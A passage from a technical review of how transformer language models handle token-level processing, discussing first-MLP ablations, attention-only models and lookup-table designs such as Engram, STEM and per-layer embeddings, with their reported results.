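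Ikeda and colleagues also scored the importance of each MLP by dividing each layout's performance loss equally among its missing MLPs. The first and last MLPs scored below average at every depth. But no layout lacked only the first MLP, and every layout that removed MLPs also widened the remaining ones, so this score is weak evidence of the first MLP's own importance.

### Where a function settles and where it has to be

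These results are compatible with the severe damage that finished models suffered when they lost their first MLP or all of block 0. The later blocks in those models were trained with a first MLP throughout, so their weights suit its output. Models that never had a first MLP learned weights that work without one.

An ablation therefore shows which layer performs a function in a particular model, but the architecture may not require that layer to perform it. Gradient descent may put token-level processing in the first MLP simply because it is easy to learn there. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks in that layer before any training, which also suggests this.

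In principle, a model doesn't need an MLP for token-level transformations, because the embedding table can store anything that depends only on the current token. If a parallel model's table stored the sum of each token's embedding and its first-MLP output, e(t) + MLP₀(t), later blocks would receive the same information about the token without a first MLP. The main difference is that block 0's attention would also read this sum. The table could even supply the constant that previous-token heads need, since training can add the same vector to every row.

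The models that Ikeda and colleagues trained could do this because they use separate tables for embedding and unembedding. But other components could also have taken over the first MLP's work. An attention head that attends to the current token applies a linear map to it, and in GPT-2 small a linear map can replace most of what the first MLP does. The first remaining MLP, which is in block 2 of the 12-block model with MLPs in the middle 70%, could then do the nonlinear part.

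Ikeda and colleagues did not examine which of these happened. Mean-ablating the first remaining MLP would show whether it had become as indispensable as the first MLP of a standard model. If it hadn't, the embeddings or the early attention layers would be more likely to have taken over the role of the missing MLPs.

In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) removed every MLP. Their models are small, with at most 87 million parameters. Removing the MLPs from a 20-block model raised the loss by 0.47 nats, but also removed 72% of the parameters. They then compared 20 attention-only blocks with four standard blocks, which have the same number of parameters. The gap shrank to less than 0.006 nats in two of three pairs of runs. In the third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end and did worse. The attention-only model uses about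 twice as much computation per token as the standard model with the same number of parameters.

Ndubuaku and colleagues prove that an attention-only model given a single token computes a linear map, apart from the rescaling done by normalisation. Nonlinear processing has to come from attention across several tokens, so this limit should matter most where there is little context. After 105 billion training tokens, the attention-only model was still 0.038 nats worse on the questions in its training documents, where there is little context, but slightly better on the reasoning and answers. Ndubuaku and colleagues also predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on educational web text, and measured 0.040.

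To investigate what takes over the MLPs' role when they are removed, Ndubuaku and colleagues tracked the stable rank of each weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions it uses strongly. In standard models, the stable rank of the MLP's output matrix kept rising for most of training, while in models without MLPs, that of attention's output matrix rose instead. They infer that attention takes over the storage of content. This is plausible, but stable rank doesn't measure what a matrix stores, and they averaged it over layers, so the result isn't specific to block 0. Their models also use one table for both embedding and unembedding, which leaves the embedding less free to take over token-level work.

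### Engram's tables of token sequences

A lookup table can also give a model information that its early layers would otherwise have to compute. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University developed a module for this called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). In their example, "Diana, Princess of Wales", the first few layers of a language model represent only the country at "Wales", and the model takes about six layers to identify the person. A table of common token sequences could supply this information in one step.

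At each position, Engram works as follows:

1. It replaces each token with an ID that ignores differences such as capital letters. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
2. It takes the last two IDs and the last three IDs and applies eight hash functions to each sequence. Each function turns the sequence into a row number in its own table. Two sequences may share a row in one table but are unlikely to share rows in all eight.
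3. It joins the 16 vectors from these rows into one vector, e.
4. It compares e with the residual stream h to compute a gate between 0 and 1:

α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(W_K e) / √d)

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and d is the width of the stream. Engram multiplies W_V e by the gate α, applies a small convolution over nearby positions and adds the result to the stream. The gate lets the model ignore an entry that doesn't fit the context, for example because another sequence shares the row. α was high at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales".

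Engram keeps the MLPs and adds lookup tables. Cheng and colleagues started from a mixture-of-experts model with 30 blocks and 26.7 billion parameters. They reduced the number of routed experts in each MLP layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for tables in blocks 1 and 14, which total 5.7 billion parameters. Both versions trained on the same 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

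The lookup tables lowered the loss on the Pile from 1.960 to 1.950. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 50.9 to 55.9. Scores on two tests of factual recall rose less, from 48.8 to 50.7 on TriviaQA and from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger gain in reasoning to the tables doing some of the early layers' work, which leaves more of the model's depth for other work.

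One of their three kinds of evidence for this is that, under the logit lens, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final output than in the model without tables. This is weak evidence, because the information the tables add about common phrases could move the residual stream towards the output even if the early layers did as much work as before.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the two models' internal representations. The fifth layer of the model with Engram was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without it. They call this functionally equivalent to greater depth, but they measured it only at the last tokens of names, where the tables should help most. Similar representations also don't prove that the layers do similar work.

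The third experiment is more informative about where to place a table. It tested a single Engram module at different depths in a smaller model with 12 blocks, whose loss without tables was 1.808. The loss was lowest, at 1.770, with the module in block 1. Block 0 was worse, and the benefit declined in deeper blocks. The paper suggests that the gate needs one round of attention to judge the context, while a table deeper in the model comes too late to save the early layers much computation.

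Engram acts before a block's own attention, so the best position is directly after block 0. Busigin and Pinter report that Llama 2 also begins to join the pieces of a word there. Since Engram's tables hold only sequences of two or three tokens, they seem to help more with this joining than with the token-level step before it, which the embedding and block 0 still perform. None of the three experiments measures how much the model depends on its first MLP. Mean-ablating that MLP in both 26.7-billion-parameter models would directly test whether the tables reduce this dependence.

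Cheng and colleagues also switched off the tables in a trained model. Its TriviaQA score fell to 29% of the original, while its scores on reading comprehension tests stayed at 81–93%. They conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's factual knowledge. But a model trained without tables scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, 96% of the score of the model trained with them. A model can evidently store this knowledge elsewhere if it has no tables, just as it can do token-level work without a first MLP. Some of the drop may also come from disruption to the rest of the model, which never trained without the tables.

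Large released models now use this design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a language model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion elsewhere. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that these tables are in the same two blocks as in the model from the original experiments. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also combines hashed token sequences with a gate that depends on context.

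An earlier DeepSeek model used token identity alone to select weights in its early MLPs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that in the first several blocks, a fixed hash of the current token's ID determines which experts process that token. The vector those experts receive still contains context.

### Token tables inside and beside MLPs

Other designs look up one token at a time, which brings them closer to what the first MLP does in Pythia. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, put such a table inside the gated MLP. STEM replaces the term W_up x with a row from the table, so the output is

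W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ U[t])

where U[t] is a learned vector for the current token t. Each layer has its own table. The token alone determines U[t], while the context still affects the output through the gate.

In a 350-million-parameter model, Sadhukhan and colleagues replaced different shares of the MLPs and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks:

| Version | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Average score |
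|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MLPs | 0.37 billion | 0.37 billion | 49.72 |
| Tables in one third of MLPs | 1.14 billion | 0.35 billion | 50.90 |
| Tables in half of MLPs | 1.85 billion | 0.34 billion | 54.20 |
| Tables in all MLPs except the first | 3.25 billion | 0.30 billion | 53.43 |

The tables make the model much larger, so the gains over the standard version don't show that a table is a better use of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.22 billion total parameters that chooses experts by token ID scored 50.58, almost the same as the smallest STEM version. Context also remains important. When the table replaced the gate's matrix instead of W_up, the average score fell to 49.10, below the standard model's.

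Even the most extreme version kept an ordinary first MLP, so these results don't show whether a table could replace it. In a parallel block 0, a table could replace it without losing any context, because W_up x is already the same every time a token appears. Sadhukhan and colleagues do not measure the load on early layers, but the gains suggest that information about the current token is useful well beyond block 0.

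They also show that a token's table entries can outweigh its embedding. When they replaced the entries for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every STEM layer but kept the embedding of "Spain", the model completed "The capital of Spain is" with "Berlin". This resembles the proposed test of pairing the embedding of "key" with the first MLP's output for "keys", but it changes many layers at once and so can't isolate the effect of the early ones.

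Google's Gemma 3n models for phones and other devices use a smaller addition called per-layer embeddings. According to Sadhukhan and colleagues, each layer looks up a short vector for the current token and uses it in an extra component beside the ordinary MLP. In one version of Gemma 3n, this vector has 256 numbers, compared with an MLP width of 16,384. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) uses the same name for a different design, similar to STEM, in which a lookup table replaces part of the MLP.

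A model can come to depend on these short vectors. *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (2026) replaced every token's vector with the average for its layer. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 43.5% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it fell from 56.9% to 23.0%, about the level of guessing among four options. This mean ablation covered all layers at once, so it does not show how much the early layers use the vectors. It also does not show whether a model needs them, because this one was trained with the tables.

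*MemoryLLM* (2026) takes the idea further by making every MLP depend only on the current token, as the first MLP does in Pythia. *TIDE* (2026) instead adds token identity to the model separately, because ordinary MLPs may struggle to tell apart tokens in the same context.

Lookup tables learn little about rare tokens, which may help explain why standard models use the first MLP so heavily. *Beyond N-gram* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined a model with several token tables in each layer after 41.4 billion training tokens. The rows for rare tokens had received few updates and remained near their starting values. Adding more tables helped little because they learned nearly the same vectors for each token. The paper's design gives common tokens separate rows and lets rare tokens share rows. In a model with 0.73 billion parameters, this design reached an average score of 48.5, compared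 with 47.2 for Engram, while using a much smaller table.

The embedding table has the same problem with rare tokens, since a row gets most of its updates when its token appears in the text. The first MLP applies the same weights to every token, so what it learns from common words can also improve its processing of rare ones. Gradient descent may therefore put token-level processing in the first MLP because the MLP learns it faster, even though the embedding table could hold the same information. Comparing how models with and without a first MLP handle rare words early in pretraining would test this.
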